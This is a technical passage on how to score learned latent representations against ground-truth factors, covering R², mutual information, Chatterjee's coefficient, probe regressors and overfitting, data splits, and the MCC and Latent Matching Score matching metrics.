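If the categories are numbered and scored with ordinary R², the result depends on the arbitrary choice of numbering. Suppose cubes, balls and cones are equally common, and a latent separates cones from the other two but does not distinguish cubes from balls. With cubes, balls and cones numbered 1, 2 and 3, the best R² is 0.75. With cubes numbered 1, cones 2 and balls 3, the average is 2 at both values of the latent, so the best R² is 0. The score based on error rates is 0.5 with any numbering, because the best probe is wrong on one third of the objects and the constant guess on two thirds.

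On rendered scenes of a teapot, the better version of CITRIS had an average R² of 0.98 between each set of latents and its own factor. The highest R² with any other factor averaged 0.01. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) used the same scoring but found low scores for the matching factors and relatively high scores for other factors, on both real and synthetic data, so it concludes that the method failed to recover the factors.

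### Mutual information as an alternative

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is the same in both directions. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is log₂ k bits for k equally likely values. Suppose a factor z is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, so it has 2 bits of entropy, and let c = z². Knowing c leaves two equally likely values of z, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best R² for predicting z from c is 0, because R² depends on the squared error of a single guess, and the best guess for z is 0 whether or not c is known.

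To compare factors, researchers usually divide mutual information by an entropy, which makes the score asymmetric again. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) divides by the factor's entropy in its InfoMEC metrics. The squared latent then scores 1/2, since it supplies half the information needed to identify z. Dividing by the latent's entropy, which is 1 bit, would give 1, because the factor determines the latent.

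The normalised score can hide a serious loss of information when a factor has many values. Two of the factors in MPI3D, one of the datasets in the paper, are robot-arm positions with 40 values each. If such a position ran from left to right, centred on zero, and a latent encoded only its square, the latent would supply log₂ 20 = 4.32 of the factor's log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits. The normalised mutual information would be 0.81, even though no probe could recover whether the arm was on the left or the right.

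#### Bins and nearest neighbours

Mutual information is easy to calculate when both variables are discrete, but most latents are continuous. The standard method divides the latent's values into bins and counts how often each factor value occurs in each bin, but the number of bins can determine the result. Suppose 1,000 pictures have ten equally common hues, and the latent is unrelated to hue. The normalised mutual information should be 0, but with ten equally filled bins the estimate is about 0.02. With 100 bins of ten pictures each, it is about 0.23, because ten pictures rarely cover all ten hues evenly. If every picture has its own bin, each bin contains a single hue and the estimate is 1.

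Carbonneau and colleagues write that mutual information is at its maximum with one bin and appears low with many narrow bins. The counting formula they give does the opposite, since one bin always produces 0 and too many bins push the estimate up. Hsu and colleagues computed their binned metrics for three trained models and found that the binning strategy had a drastic effect, with no clear way to choose one.

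InfoMEC avoids bins for continuous latents by using an estimator from Ross (2014), *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, designed for one discrete and one continuous variable. For each picture, it finds the distance along the latent to the third-nearest picture with the same factor value and counts how many pictures of any value lie within that distance. For a hue with ten values, the count is about 30 if the latent is unrelated to the hue, but only 3 if the latent separates the hues. The ratio of 30 to 3 corresponds to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the full entropy of the hue. The method averages these logarithms over the pictures, with a correction for small counts. In the same three models, the results hardly changed when Hsu and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from their default of three.

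*Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data* (2019) notes that no estimator is unbiased for all continuous variables, and suggests estimating the bias on shuffled data, where the true mutual information is zero.

#### Why continuous factors are harder

When the factor z is continuous and the latent c encodes it without noise, their mutual information is infinite. This is true for c = z and also for c = z², even though squaring discards one bit of information, the sign of z. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a perfect encoding from a folded one in this setting, while R² separates them completely.

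Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) prove in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* that KSG, a widely used nearest-neighbour estimator for two continuous variables, cannot return a value above a bound that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. With 1,000 samples and three neighbours, the bound is about 10.9 bits. If a latent equals a uniform factor plus uniform noise one hundredth as wide, the true mutual information is about 6.6 bits. With noise one ten-thousandth as wide, it is about 13.3 bits, which KSG cannot reach. R² is above 0.999 in both cases, so the difference rarely matters for deciding whether the latent encodes the factor. But a high KSG estimate may reflect the sample size more than the latent. InfoMEC avoids this problem because the factors in its datasets are discrete and have finite entropy.

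Hsu and colleagues also connect the two kinds of score, using a generalised form of information that counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. For linear regression of a continuous factor, the normalised value is R². A squared latent scores zero because linear regression can only predict values centred on one point, so it cannot express that z is either 0.5 or −0.5.

### Chatterjee's coefficient in both directions

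Chatterjee's rank coefficient requires no bins or fitted probe, and it is asymmetric. Sorting the samples by the latent c and comparing ranks of the factor z tests whether the latent determines the factor, and swapping c and z tests the reverse. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, kept this asymmetry so that users can test specifically whether one variable is a function of the other.

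Suppose c = z², with z symmetric around zero. When the samples are sorted by c, neighbours have almost the same |z| but random signs. Half of the neighbouring pairs share a sign, and their ranks of z are almost equal. The other half have opposite signs, and their ranks differ by n/2 on average, where n is the number of samples. The differences add up to about n²/4, so the coefficient is about 1 − 3 × 1/4 = 0.25. Sorting by z instead gives 1. The coefficient is above zero where R² is zero, but still far from 1, as it should be for a latent that has lost the sign.

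The table compares the measures for continuous factors and unlimited data. "Readout" means predicting the factor from the latent, and "reverse" means predicting the latent from the factor.

| Latent c | Best R², readout | Best R², reverse | Chatterjee, readout | Chatterjee, reverse | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| z², z symmetric | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | infinite |
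| sin θ, raw angle from 0 to 2π | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | infinite |
| height + horizontal position, for height | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.72 bits |

The coefficient does not solve the problem of circular factors. If the angles in the third row run from −π/2 to 3π/2, its readout value falls from 0.625 to 0.25.

Chatterjee's coefficient also has a different scale from R². Chatterjee gives an example in which two variables form two round clusters, so one variable shows only which cluster a point belongs to. The coefficient was 0.48 for 200 points, while the best R² works out to about 0.86 because the clusters are far apart compared with their width. R² is the better summary if large errors matter most, but the coefficient gives a clearer warning that the latent carries no information about differences within a cluster.

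In small samples, even a perfect relation scores below 1, because the maximum is (n − 2)/(n + 1), or 0.86 for 20 samples. For an unrelated latent and a continuous factor, the coefficient's standard deviation is about √(0.4/n). This is 0.02 for 1,000 samples, so a coefficient of 0.25 would be clear evidence of dependence at that sample size. In Chatterjee's simulations with 100 samples, the coefficient was better than competing tests at detecting oscillating relations but worse at detecting noisy straight lines and circles. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) studies a variant that compares each sample with several neighbours to improve detection.

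The coefficient places no limit on how jagged the function may be, so a high value can come from an artificial code. Chatterjee applied it to 700 measurements of pea sizes that Francis Galton collected in 1875. The coefficient was 0.11 for predicting the daughter plant's pea size from the mother's, but 0.92 for predicting the mother's from the daughter's, apparently because of a quirk in how the data were recorded. All 46 daughters with size 13.77 had mothers with size 15, while all 37 daughters with size 13.92 had mothers with size 17. A smooth curve could not follow such jumps. When a latent has a coefficient near 1 but a smooth probe has a low held-out R², this kind of code is a likely explanation.

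## Choosing the regressor and avoiding overfitting

A single-latent probe estimates the average of the factor z at each value of the latent c. A dataset rarely contains two samples with the same latent value, so the regressor has to use samples with similar values. If it averages over too wide a range, it misses real curvature in the relationship, and if the range is too narrow, it fits noise. Every regressor has at least one setting, or a built-in assumption about shape, that controls this trade-off.

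### What extra capacity costs

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for bin averages. This probe divides the latent's range into B intervals and predicts the mean factor value of the fitting samples in each interval. The fitted curve is a step function, and B sets its capacity.

Suppose the latent carries no information about the factor, and 200 fitting samples fall evenly into 20 bins. Each bin's mean is computed from its own ten samples, so their squared deviations from it add up to nine times the factor's variance on average, or 180 times the variance over all 20 bins. The squared deviations of all 200 samples from the overall mean add up to 199 times the variance on average. The expected training R² is therefore about 1 − 180/199, or 0.095. On new samples, the noise in each ten-sample mean adds one tenth of the factor's variance to the prediction error, so the held-out R² is about −0.10.

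Too few bins also lower the score. Suppose the factor equals the latent and is uniformly distributed. Each of the B bins then covers 1/B of the range. The variance of a uniform variable is proportional to the square of its range, so the variance left within the bins is 1/B² of the total, and R² cannot exceed 1 − 1/B². This cap is 0.96 for five bins, 0.99 for ten and 0.9975 for twenty.

Both costs appear in one formula. If the latent is uniform, the average of z rises in a straight line with c, and the correlation ratio is η, the held-out R² with n fitting samples is roughly

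1 − (1 − η + η/B²)(1 + B/n).

The table gives values for 200 fitting samples, first for an uninformative latent and then for one with η = 0.5.

| Bins | Samples per bin | Training R², η = 0 | Held-out R², η = 0 | Training R², η = 0.5 | Held-out R², η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
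| 50 | 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Training R² keeps rising as bins are added, while held-out R² peaks at seven or eight bins. The best number of bins is close to the cube root of 2nη/(1 − η), which is 7 for the latent in the table, 27 for the same latent with 10,000 samples, and 20 for a cleaner latent (η = 0.95) with 200 samples. The right capacity therefore depends on η, which the probe is supposed to measure, so it has to be chosen from the data rather than in advance.

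Common default settings suit large samples. Locatello and colleagues used 20 bins on 10,000 points to estimate mutual information. In a bin-average probe, 20 bins would raise the training R² of an uninformative latent by only about 0.002 (19/9,999) with 10,000 points, but by about 0.19 with 100 points.

The position of the bin edges also affects the score. If a uniform factor z runs from −1 to 1 and the latent is z³, ten bins of equal width score at most 0.95, because 58% of the samples fall in the middle two. Ten bins with equal numbers of samples reach 0.99, as they would for any increasing encoding of a uniform factor.

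Jumps are harder to fit. The latent that shifts the colour wheel by half a turn has a jump at 0.5. Four equal bins put an edge there and give an R² of 0.94. With five bins, the middle one mixes very low and very high hues and predicts 0.5 for all of them, so R² falls to 0.48.

### Nearest neighbours, trees and forests

A nearest-neighbour probe predicts the average factor value of the k fitting samples whose latents are closest. It assumes only that similar latents go with similar factor values. A smaller k gives the probe more capacity. With k = 1, every fitting sample is its own nearest neighbour, so training R² is 1. If the latent is uninformative, the held-out prediction is a random draw from the factor's distribution, so the error has twice the factor's variance and held-out R² is −1. For larger k, an uninformative latent gives a training R² of about 1/k and a held-out R² of about −1/k,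 so ten neighbours give about the same scores as 20 bins of ten samples.

With k = 1, nearest-neighbor regression gives even a good latent a low score. The held-out R² is about 2η − 1, where η is the fraction of the factor's variance that the latent explains, so a latent that explains half of the variance scores about 0.

A large k biases predictions at the edges of the latent's range, where all the neighbours lie on one side. If 200 samples are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and the factor equals the latent, a probe with k = 50 predicts 0.125 at the lower end, where the true value is 0.

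A regression tree splits the latent at a threshold, splits each part again, and predicts the mean factor value in each final part, or leaf. With one input, it is a bin-average probe whose bin edges are fitted to the data. This helps when the factor jumps, because the tree can place a threshold at the jump. The number of leaves, or the minimum number of samples per leaf, sets the tree's capacity. Searching for the best thresholds gives a tree more freedom to fit noise than the same number of fixed bins. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one sample, with thresholds halfway between neighbouring latent values, is the one-nearest-neighbour probe.

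A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, but it can still overfit when there is only one input. About 63% of the resamples contain the sample nearest to a given point, and most of the rest contain the next nearest. If the trees are fully grown, the forest's prediction therefore gives the nearest samples weights of about 0.63, 0.23, 0.09 and so on. The squares of these weights add up to 0.46, so an uninformative latent has a held-out R² of about −0.46, while its training R² is about 0.80.

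Carbonneau and colleagues warn that a random forest without properly tuned settings overfits and makes the factors look easier to recover than they are. This happens when the forest is scored on the samples it was fitted to. On separate samples, overfitting lowers the score. They recommend cross-validation, which fits and scores the probe on several different splits of the data, but note that it makes the forest-based metric the slowest of those they implemented. With one latent as input, cross-validation takes little computation.

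### Monotone and smooth curves

Isotonic regression fits a monotone step function. It has no capacity setting, because the data determine where the steps go, and it overfits little, because the curve can move in only one direction. For an uninformative latent and 200 samples, the fitted curve has about six levels on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9). If the direction is fixed in advance and the factor is Gaussian, the expected training R² is 4.9/199, or about 0.025, and the held-out R² is about −0.03. Isotonic regression is weak at the ends of the range, where a level may depend on a single extreme sample, and on encodings that change direction or jump back, such as the half-turn hue.

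A cubic spline joins several cubic curves smoothly at points called knots. It assumes that the factor changes gradually with the latent. Its capacity depends on the number of knots and, often, on a penalty on large coefficients. An unpenalised spline with six knots, including the two ends of the range, has eight coefficients. With 200 samples and an uninformative latent, its held-out R² is about −8/200 = −0.04, which is less than half as far below zero as with 20 bins. The spline also usually fits a gentle curve better than bins do.

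Splines fit jumps poorly. A single cubic fitted to the half-turn hue has an R² of 0.58. Extra knots narrow the region where the fit is poor, but the curve still overshoots on both sides of the jump. Predicting the hue's sine and cosine avoids the problem.

Predictions are also unreliable at the ends of the latent's range. For a cubic fitted to n evenly spread latent values, the variance of the prediction due to noise averages 4σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance, but is 16σ²/n at either end. It grows quickly beyond the last fitting sample. A single bad prediction can greatly lower R². Suppose 99 of 100 test predictions are perfect and the last one misses by ten standard deviations of the factor. The squared errors then sum to about the same as the squared deviations from the mean, so R² is about 0. Limiting predictions to the range of factor values in the fitting data prevents this, provided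 the rule is set before anyone looks at the scores.

Kernel ridge regression adds up bumps, one centred on each fitting sample, and penalises large bumps. The bump shape determines the smoothness. Gaussian bumps give smooth curves, while the Laplacian kernel exp(−|c − c′|) gives continuous curves with corners. Narrower bumps and a smaller penalty both raise capacity. Three things commonly go wrong:

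- A fixed width may not suit the latent's scale. If all the latents lie within 0.01 of each other, the Laplacian kernel is above 0.99 for every pair, so the curve is nearly flat unless the penalty is tiny. If neighbouring latents are 50 units apart, the bumps barely overlap. Dividing the latent by its standard deviation before fitting solves most of this.
- The penalty pulls predictions towards zero. At an isolated sample with factor value z, the prediction is z/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty. Subtracting the factor's mean first makes the predictions shrink towards the mean instead.
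- The standard method has to store and solve a system with n² entries, which is 100 million for 10,000 samples. Most implementations for large datasets use only a subset of the bumps, and this limits the curve again.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

Boosted trees start from the factor's mean and add many small trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. The fitted function is a staircase with many small steps. Its capacity depends on the number of trees, their depth and the learning rate, which scales down each tree's contribution. The scikit-learn default is 100 trees with up to eight leaves each and a learning rate of 0.1. Together these trees can use up to 700 thresholds, but 200 samples have only 199 gaps between them where a threshold can go. The defaults therefore suit thousands of samples better than hundreds. Locatello and colleagues used them for DCI with 10,000 fitting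 points and 5,000 test points.

Stopping boosting too early causes underfitting. Even if every tree fit the remaining error exactly, a learning rate of 0.1 would leave 90% of it after each step. After ten trees, 35% of the original error would remain and R² would be 0.88, even for a latent that determines the factor perfectly. After 100 trees, almost none would remain.

A small neural network with one input usually produces a smooth curve. Its width, the penalty on its weights and the length of training all affect its capacity. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units has about 17,000 parameters, but this count is a poor guide to how jagged the fitted curve is, because training normally fits the broad shape before the sharp bends. Training may therefore stop before the network has fitted steep parts and jumps. The result also depends on the random starting weights, so two fits to the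 same data can differ.

### How the regressors compare on trained models

*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) compares several of these regressors at sample sizes from 5 to 10,000. The goal was to translate a trained model's latents into named concepts with as few labelled examples as possible. The paper's estimator matches latents to factors with a Group Lasso, a regression penalty that keeps or drops all of a latent's terms together, and fits the functions in the same step.

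They tested a straight line, a cubic spline with six knots, a Laplacian kernel limited to 20 components, and a neural network with two layers of 128 units. They trained a separate neural network on each latent to predict all the factors, and used the resulting R² values to match latents to factors. The scores are averages over the matched pairs and over 50 random seeds.

In the Action Sparsity data, a random invertible network turns ten factors into 20 observed numbers. For this dataset, the table shows results for latents from DMS-VAE, an autoencoder trained to favour sparse links between actions and latents. The Temporal Causal3DIdent data contain rendered images of objects with changing positions, rotations, colours and shapes. The latents for these images come from CITRIS-VAE, a version of the CITRIS method.

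| Data and model | Probe | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Sparsity, DMS-VAE | Linear | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Spline | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| | Laplacian kernel | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Neural network | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Causal3DIdent, CITRIS-VAE | Linear | −0.35 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
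| | Spline | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| | Laplacian kernel | −0.37 | −0.04 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| | Neural network | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

On Action Sparsity, the linear fit scores within 0.02 of the best probe with 100 or more labels, so the encoding is close to linear. The neural network's score does not change between 1,000 and 10,000 labels. The missing 0.21 is therefore more likely information that the matched latents lack than a failure of the probe.

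On Causal3DIdent, spline regression overtakes linear regression at 100 labels and leads by 0.11 at 10,000. The neural network is another 0.10 ahead and still improving, so 0.65 may understate what the latents contain. However, the model assigns a group of its 32 latents to each factor, so these are not strictly single-latent scores, and part of the network's lead may come from combining latents within a group. Several factors are angles, and the paper's R² formula uses ordinary squared error. If the angles were entered as raw numbers, some of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the jump in value where the circle wraps around.

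The scores at ten labels combine two kinds of error, matching a factor to the wrong latent and fitting the curve poorly. Even a perfect fit is useless if the latent is wrong. With CITRIS-VAE, matching with the neural network assigned 37% of the factors to the wrong latents, compared with 49% for the line and 64% for the spline. By 100 labels, the rate was at most 3% for these three probes but still 15% for the Laplacian kernel.

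With only five labels, the regressors' scores differed greatly. On Action Sparsity with DMS-VAE, the neural network scored 0.21 and the line −0.29, while the spline scored below −100. Five labels cannot determine a spline's eight coefficients, so the curve can take almost any value between and beyond the samples. But on Causal3DIdent with iVAE, another type of autoencoder, the neural network did worse than the line, scoring −4.29 against −0.88.

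The penalty can matter as much as the type of curve. With iVAE on Action Sparsity, the spline scored 0.27 at 10,000 labels and the neural network 0.31. Fokkema and colleagues also tried a two-stage version, which used 20% of the data to match latents to factors and then fitted the same kind of spline to the rest with a ridge penalty on squared coefficients. This version also scored 0.31, so the spline was flexible enough and the original fitting procedure had lowered its score. Something similar may explain why the Laplacian kernel's score on Action Sparsity stayed at 0.70 however many labels were added.

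These results favour a lightly penalised spline as the default for a single latent with at least 100 or so samples. The neural network took about 100 times as much computing time in the main comparison and gained little where each factor had a single latent. With 10 or 20 samples, a line is usually better. The paper's theory for its feature-based estimator also supports using simpler curves when labels are scarce, because the number of labels that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of curve coefficients per latent.

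### Splitting the data

A reliable score needs three separate sets of samples. The fitting set determines the curve, the tuning set determines its capacity, and the scoring set provides the reported R². Scaling constants, bin edges and knot positions should come from the fitting set. When data are scarce, the capacity can be set by cross-validation within the fitting and tuning samples, as long as the scoring set is excluded.

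The scoring set needs to be large enough to estimate R² precisely. For roughly Gaussian data, if the true R² is R and there are m scoring samples, the standard error of the estimate is about 2√R(1 − R)/√m. An 80/20 split of 1,000 samples leaves 200 for scoring, which gives a standard error of 0.05 at R = 0.5. With 5,000 scoring samples, it falls to 0.01.

Choosing the regressor's capacity on the same samples used to score it inflates the score. If eight settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.07 too high on average. The actual inflation is smaller because all the settings use the same samples, which makes their errors strongly correlated. Fokkema and colleagues report the best of eight penalties at each sample size. If they chose the penalty using the reported scores, their results are slightly inflated, mostly at 10 and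 20 labels. The inflation would be too small to explain the large differences at 10,000 labels.

Every probe in a comparison should be tuned equally thoroughly. In a separate test of how useful the representations were, Locatello and colleagues chose the penalty for a linear classifier from ten values by five-fold cross-validation, but left boosted trees at their default settings. A difference in performance between two such probes partly reflects the unequal tuning.

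Near-duplicate pictures can make an uninformative latent appear to encode the factor. Suppose a dataset has 100 scenes with ten almost identical pictures of each, and the latent is unrelated to the factor but nearly constant within a scene. After a random 80/20 split of the pictures, almost every test picture has a near-copy in the fitting set. A one-nearest-neighbour probe matches each test picture to its near-copy and scores close to 1. If all the pictures of a scene are kept on the same side of the split, the same probe scores about −1. A probe with 20 bins scores about 0.2 with the random split and about −0.25 with the split by scene.

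Video and simulated sequences have the same problem. In Temporal Causal3DIdent, the background hue typically changes by about 0.15 radians, or 9 degrees, from one frame to the next, apart from occasional random resets. A random split of the frames would put nearly the same hues in the training and test sets. Assigning whole sequences to one set or the other is safer, as is assigning long blocks with gaps between them. If a program generates the data, drawing new factor values for each test image avoids the problem.

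### Checking and reporting the fit

A plot of the factor against the latent, with the fitted curve drawn over the scoring samples, shows most of the failures above. Wide steps suggest too few bins or leaves, and a curve that bends toward individual fitting samples suggests too much capacity. Extreme values at the ends suggest a spline that needs limits or fewer knots. If the samples form two branches, as when the latent is the square of the factor, more capacity will not help.

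A training R² far above the held-out R² indicates overfitting, while low values of both indicate either an uninformative latent or a probe that is too rigid. Refitting with twice the capacity, or with half the data, helps distinguish these cases. Plotting error against capacity gives a loss-capacity curve, which can also show how simply a factor is encoded.

Researchers should repeat the whole procedure with different random splits and, for neural networks, different starting weights. Repeated splits of one dataset overlap, so their spread is only a rough guide to the uncertainty. A claim about a training method, rather than one particular model, also requires retraining the model. In Locatello and colleagues' study, the choice of method and its regularisation strength together explained 59% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

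Negative scores should stay in the results. Suppose five splits give 0.10, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.20. Their mean is −0.05, but replacing the negative values with 0 raises it to 0.03 and suggests a weak encoding. A score of −0.50 is also a sign that the probe has overfitted, and replacing it with 0 would hide that. Fokkema and colleagues mark scores below −100 with a symbol, so readers can see where a probe failed.

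Carbonneau and colleagues' implementation replaces negative values with 0, and its scale differs from that of R². For factors between 0 and 1, they define the score as 1 minus six times the mean squared error. If the factor is uniform over that range, always predicting the mean gives an error of 1/12 and a score of 0.5, so a probe that has learned nothing useful can appear half successful. For such a factor, the score reaches 0 only when R² is −1.

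The regressor belongs in the report too. Locatello and colleagues used boosted trees, mutual information and a linear classifier on one latent at a time to measure how latents relate to factors in the same models, and the three methods generally ranked the models differently. They suspect that some of the classifier's scores for weakly related latents and factors came from chance correlations and poor optimisation. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark based on detailed simulations, defines R² for blocks of latents using a regression function that may be linear or nonlinear. Two results that follow this definition may not be comparable unless they state the regressor, how its capacity was chosen, and how many samples were used for fitting and scoring.

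## Scoring many latents against many factors

A trained model usually has tens or thousands of latents, and the person testing it rarely knows in advance which one should encode a given factor, such as a ball's height. The usual approach is to score every latent against every factor and look for the best pairs. However, one latent may be the best candidate for two factors, and the best of many scores can be high by chance.

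### Building the score matrix

Each entry of the score matrix is the held-out R² of a probe that predicts one factor (the column) from one latent (the row). A model with 32 latents and 8 factors needs 256 probes, while one with 4,096 latents and 10 factors needs 40,960, which is easy with bins or splines but slow with neural networks. Every entry should use the same regressor, tuning procedure and data splits so that the scores are comparable.

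Angles and categories need their own scores, such as the R² of the sine and cosine pair for angles and the score based on error rates for categories. These can share a matrix with ordinary R², because in each case 0 means no better than a constant guess and 1 means perfect prediction.

### Matching latents to factors

Suppose three latents have these scores for a ball's height, horizontal position and size:

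| | Height | Horizontal position | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Choosing the best latent for each factor separately assigns c₁ to both height and horizontal position and leaves c₂ unused. A greedy rule avoids the duplicate by repeatedly taking the highest remaining score and deleting its row and column. It takes c₃ for size (0.90), then c₁ for height (0.55), and then must pair c₂ with horizontal position (0), for a total of 1.45. Pairing c₁ with horizontal position, c₂ with height and c₃ with size gives 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.85, the highest total of the six possible matchings.

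Finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total is called the assignment problem. Ten latents and ten factors allow 3,628,800 matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. In Python, SciPy's `linear_sum_assignment` solves the assignment problem. Negative entries can count as 0 when choosing the matching, since a score of 0 or below means the probe is useless for that pair, but the reported scores should keep their signs.

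The best matching describes the representation as a whole. In the example, it assigns c₁ to horizontal position even though c₁ predicts height better than any other latent. Someone who only wants to know which latent best encodes height should read down the height column and choose c₁.

If there are more latents than factors, the matching leaves some latents out. *CausalVerse* also defines an "over-complete MCC", which first selects the latents that best match the factors and then computes MCC on those. The ordinary matching already searches over all the latents, so the extra step cannot raise the score. Both versions pick the best-matching latents from a larger set, and neither corrects for latents that match well by chance.

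If there are fewer latents than factors, the average depends on how the factors without a latent are scored. Joshi and colleagues tested an encoder that kept one of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the other nine. Its MCC was 1.0 because their version averages only over matched pairs. Counting each missing factor as 0 would give 0.1, which describes the encoder much better.

One-to-one matching also penalises a model that spreads a factor over several latents. When Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor in two latents, its sine and its cosine, MCC was about 0.85. With ten latents per factor, MCC fell to about 0.65, although the latents together still determined every factor.

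### Reading the matched matrix

Reordering the rows so that each matched pair lies on the diagonal makes the matrix easier to read. In the example, the order c₂, c₁, c₃ gives diagonal entries of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.90. If the factors are independent and the model separates them perfectly, the diagonal entries are 1 and all others are 0.

The usual summary is the mean of the diagonal, here 0.62. The mean doesn't show that only one of the three factors has a good latent, so the lowest diagonal entry is worth reporting too. The largest off-diagonal entry, 0.55 for c₁ and height, is higher than c₁'s own diagonal entry, which shows that the one-to-one rule prevented c₁ from being matched with height, the factor it predicts best.

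An off-diagonal entry can be high for different reasons. A latent with two high entries in its row predicts two factors, either because it mixes them or because the factors are correlated in the data. If a factor has two high entries in its column, two latents encode it, and they may be copies of each other. The highest entry alone does not distinguish these cases, so it is better to publish the whole matrix, or at least the second-highest entry in each row and column. This check should include latents left out of the matching, since they may be the copies.

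A model can have a low diagonal and still encode the factors. On three simulated image scenes in *CausalVerse*, four methods trained without factor labels had average MCCs between 0.26 and 0.58. For three of the four, a regression on whole blocks of latents had an average R² between 0.84 and 0.97. Two of those three are designed to recover blocks, so their low MCC is expected.

### The Latent Matching Score

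MCC fills the matrix with absolute Pearson correlations, which understate curved encodings. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the matching step but allows other scores in the matrix. Its Latent Matching Score (LMS) is the highest average score that any one-to-one matching can reach. The score can be any measure of how well a latent, or a block of latents, predicts a factor or block of factors. LMS equals MCC when the score is absolute Pearson correlation and the latents are matched individually.

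They used it to test additive decoders, which draw one image from each block of latents and add the images together. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model with such a decoder separates the blocks if it reconstructs its training images perfectly. The theorem guarantees recovery of each block only up to an invertible and possibly nonlinear function, so Pearson correlation would have been too strict.

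The data were pictures of two balls. In one dataset only the heights varied, so each ball had one factor and the score was the Spearman correlation. The training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half, which allowed a separate test on pictures that did. In the other datasets each ball moved in two directions, and the score was the R² of a regression tree that predicted a ball's two coordinates from two latents. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

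| Data | Score | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights only | Spearman | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Heights only, both balls in upper half | Spearman | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Two coordinates per ball, independent | Tree R² | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Two coordinates per ball, dependent | Tree R² | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Both decoders reconstructed the images well, so reconstruction error alone would not have shown the difference. The ordinary decoder's score of 0.71 is close to what complete mixing would produce, since a latent equal to the sum of two independent, uniformly distributed heights would score 0.70.

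Each tree had two latents as input, so the tree scores are not single-latent scores. The ordinary decoder has no natural blocks, so Lachapelle and colleagues also searched over ways of pairing its four latents. That search can only have raised the ordinary decoder's score, so it does not explain the additive decoder's lead.

When the theory guarantees that the latents are scaled copies of the factors, Pearson MCC is enough. The full method in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* reached an MCC of 0.86 in simulations on the block of latents with this guarantee.

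### Fitting all latents at once

A score matrix judges each latent alone. The Group Lasso method of Fokkema and colleagues instead lets all the latents compete to predict a factor. It first expands each latent cⱼ into a list of p features φ(cⱼ), such as the terms of a spline. For each factor z, it then chooses coefficients βⱼ for every latent that minimise

(1/n) Σ (z − Σⱼ φ(cⱼ)·βⱼ)² + λ√p Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖,

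where the first sum runs over the n samples and ‖βⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent j's squared coefficients. The second term is the Group Lasso penalty, and a larger λ sets more latents' coefficients to exactly zero. The latent with the largest ‖βⱼ‖ is the strongest candidate for the factor.

A simple case shows how the penalty works. Suppose that z and all the features have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the features are uncorrelated. The strength of latent j is then

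‖βⱼ‖ = rⱼ − λ√p/2, or 0 if this is negative,

where rⱼ² is the R² of latent j alone on the fitting data. If two latents have R² values of 0.64 and 0.01, and λ√p is 0.3, their strengths are 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 and 0. In this case the method ranks the latents exactly as single-latent probes would.

Scoring latents one at a time and fitting them jointly can produce different rankings when the latents are correlated. Suppose c₁ is an exact copy of the height and c₂ is the same height plus noise of equal variance. Alone, c₁ explains 100% of the variance in height and c₂ explains 50%. In a joint linear fit, c₂ adds nothing to c₁, so the penalty sets its coefficient to zero. The joint fit makes it clearer which latent to choose, but hides that c₂ contains information about height.

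The strongest latent for one factor may also be the strongest for another, so Fokkema and colleagues solve an assignment problem to find the one-to-one matching with the greatest total strength. They prove that the linear version finds the correct matching with high probability if the true strengths are large enough and the latents are nearly uncorrelated. The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of latents.

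The guarantee is very conservative. The formula gives about 83,000 labels as sufficient for a 95% chance of a correct matching when there are ten factors, each latent has one feature and explains 75% of its factor's variance, and correlations between latents are at most 1/28. In the experiments, the linear version made no errors with 20 labels on the ten-factor Action Sparsity data with DMS-VAE latents.

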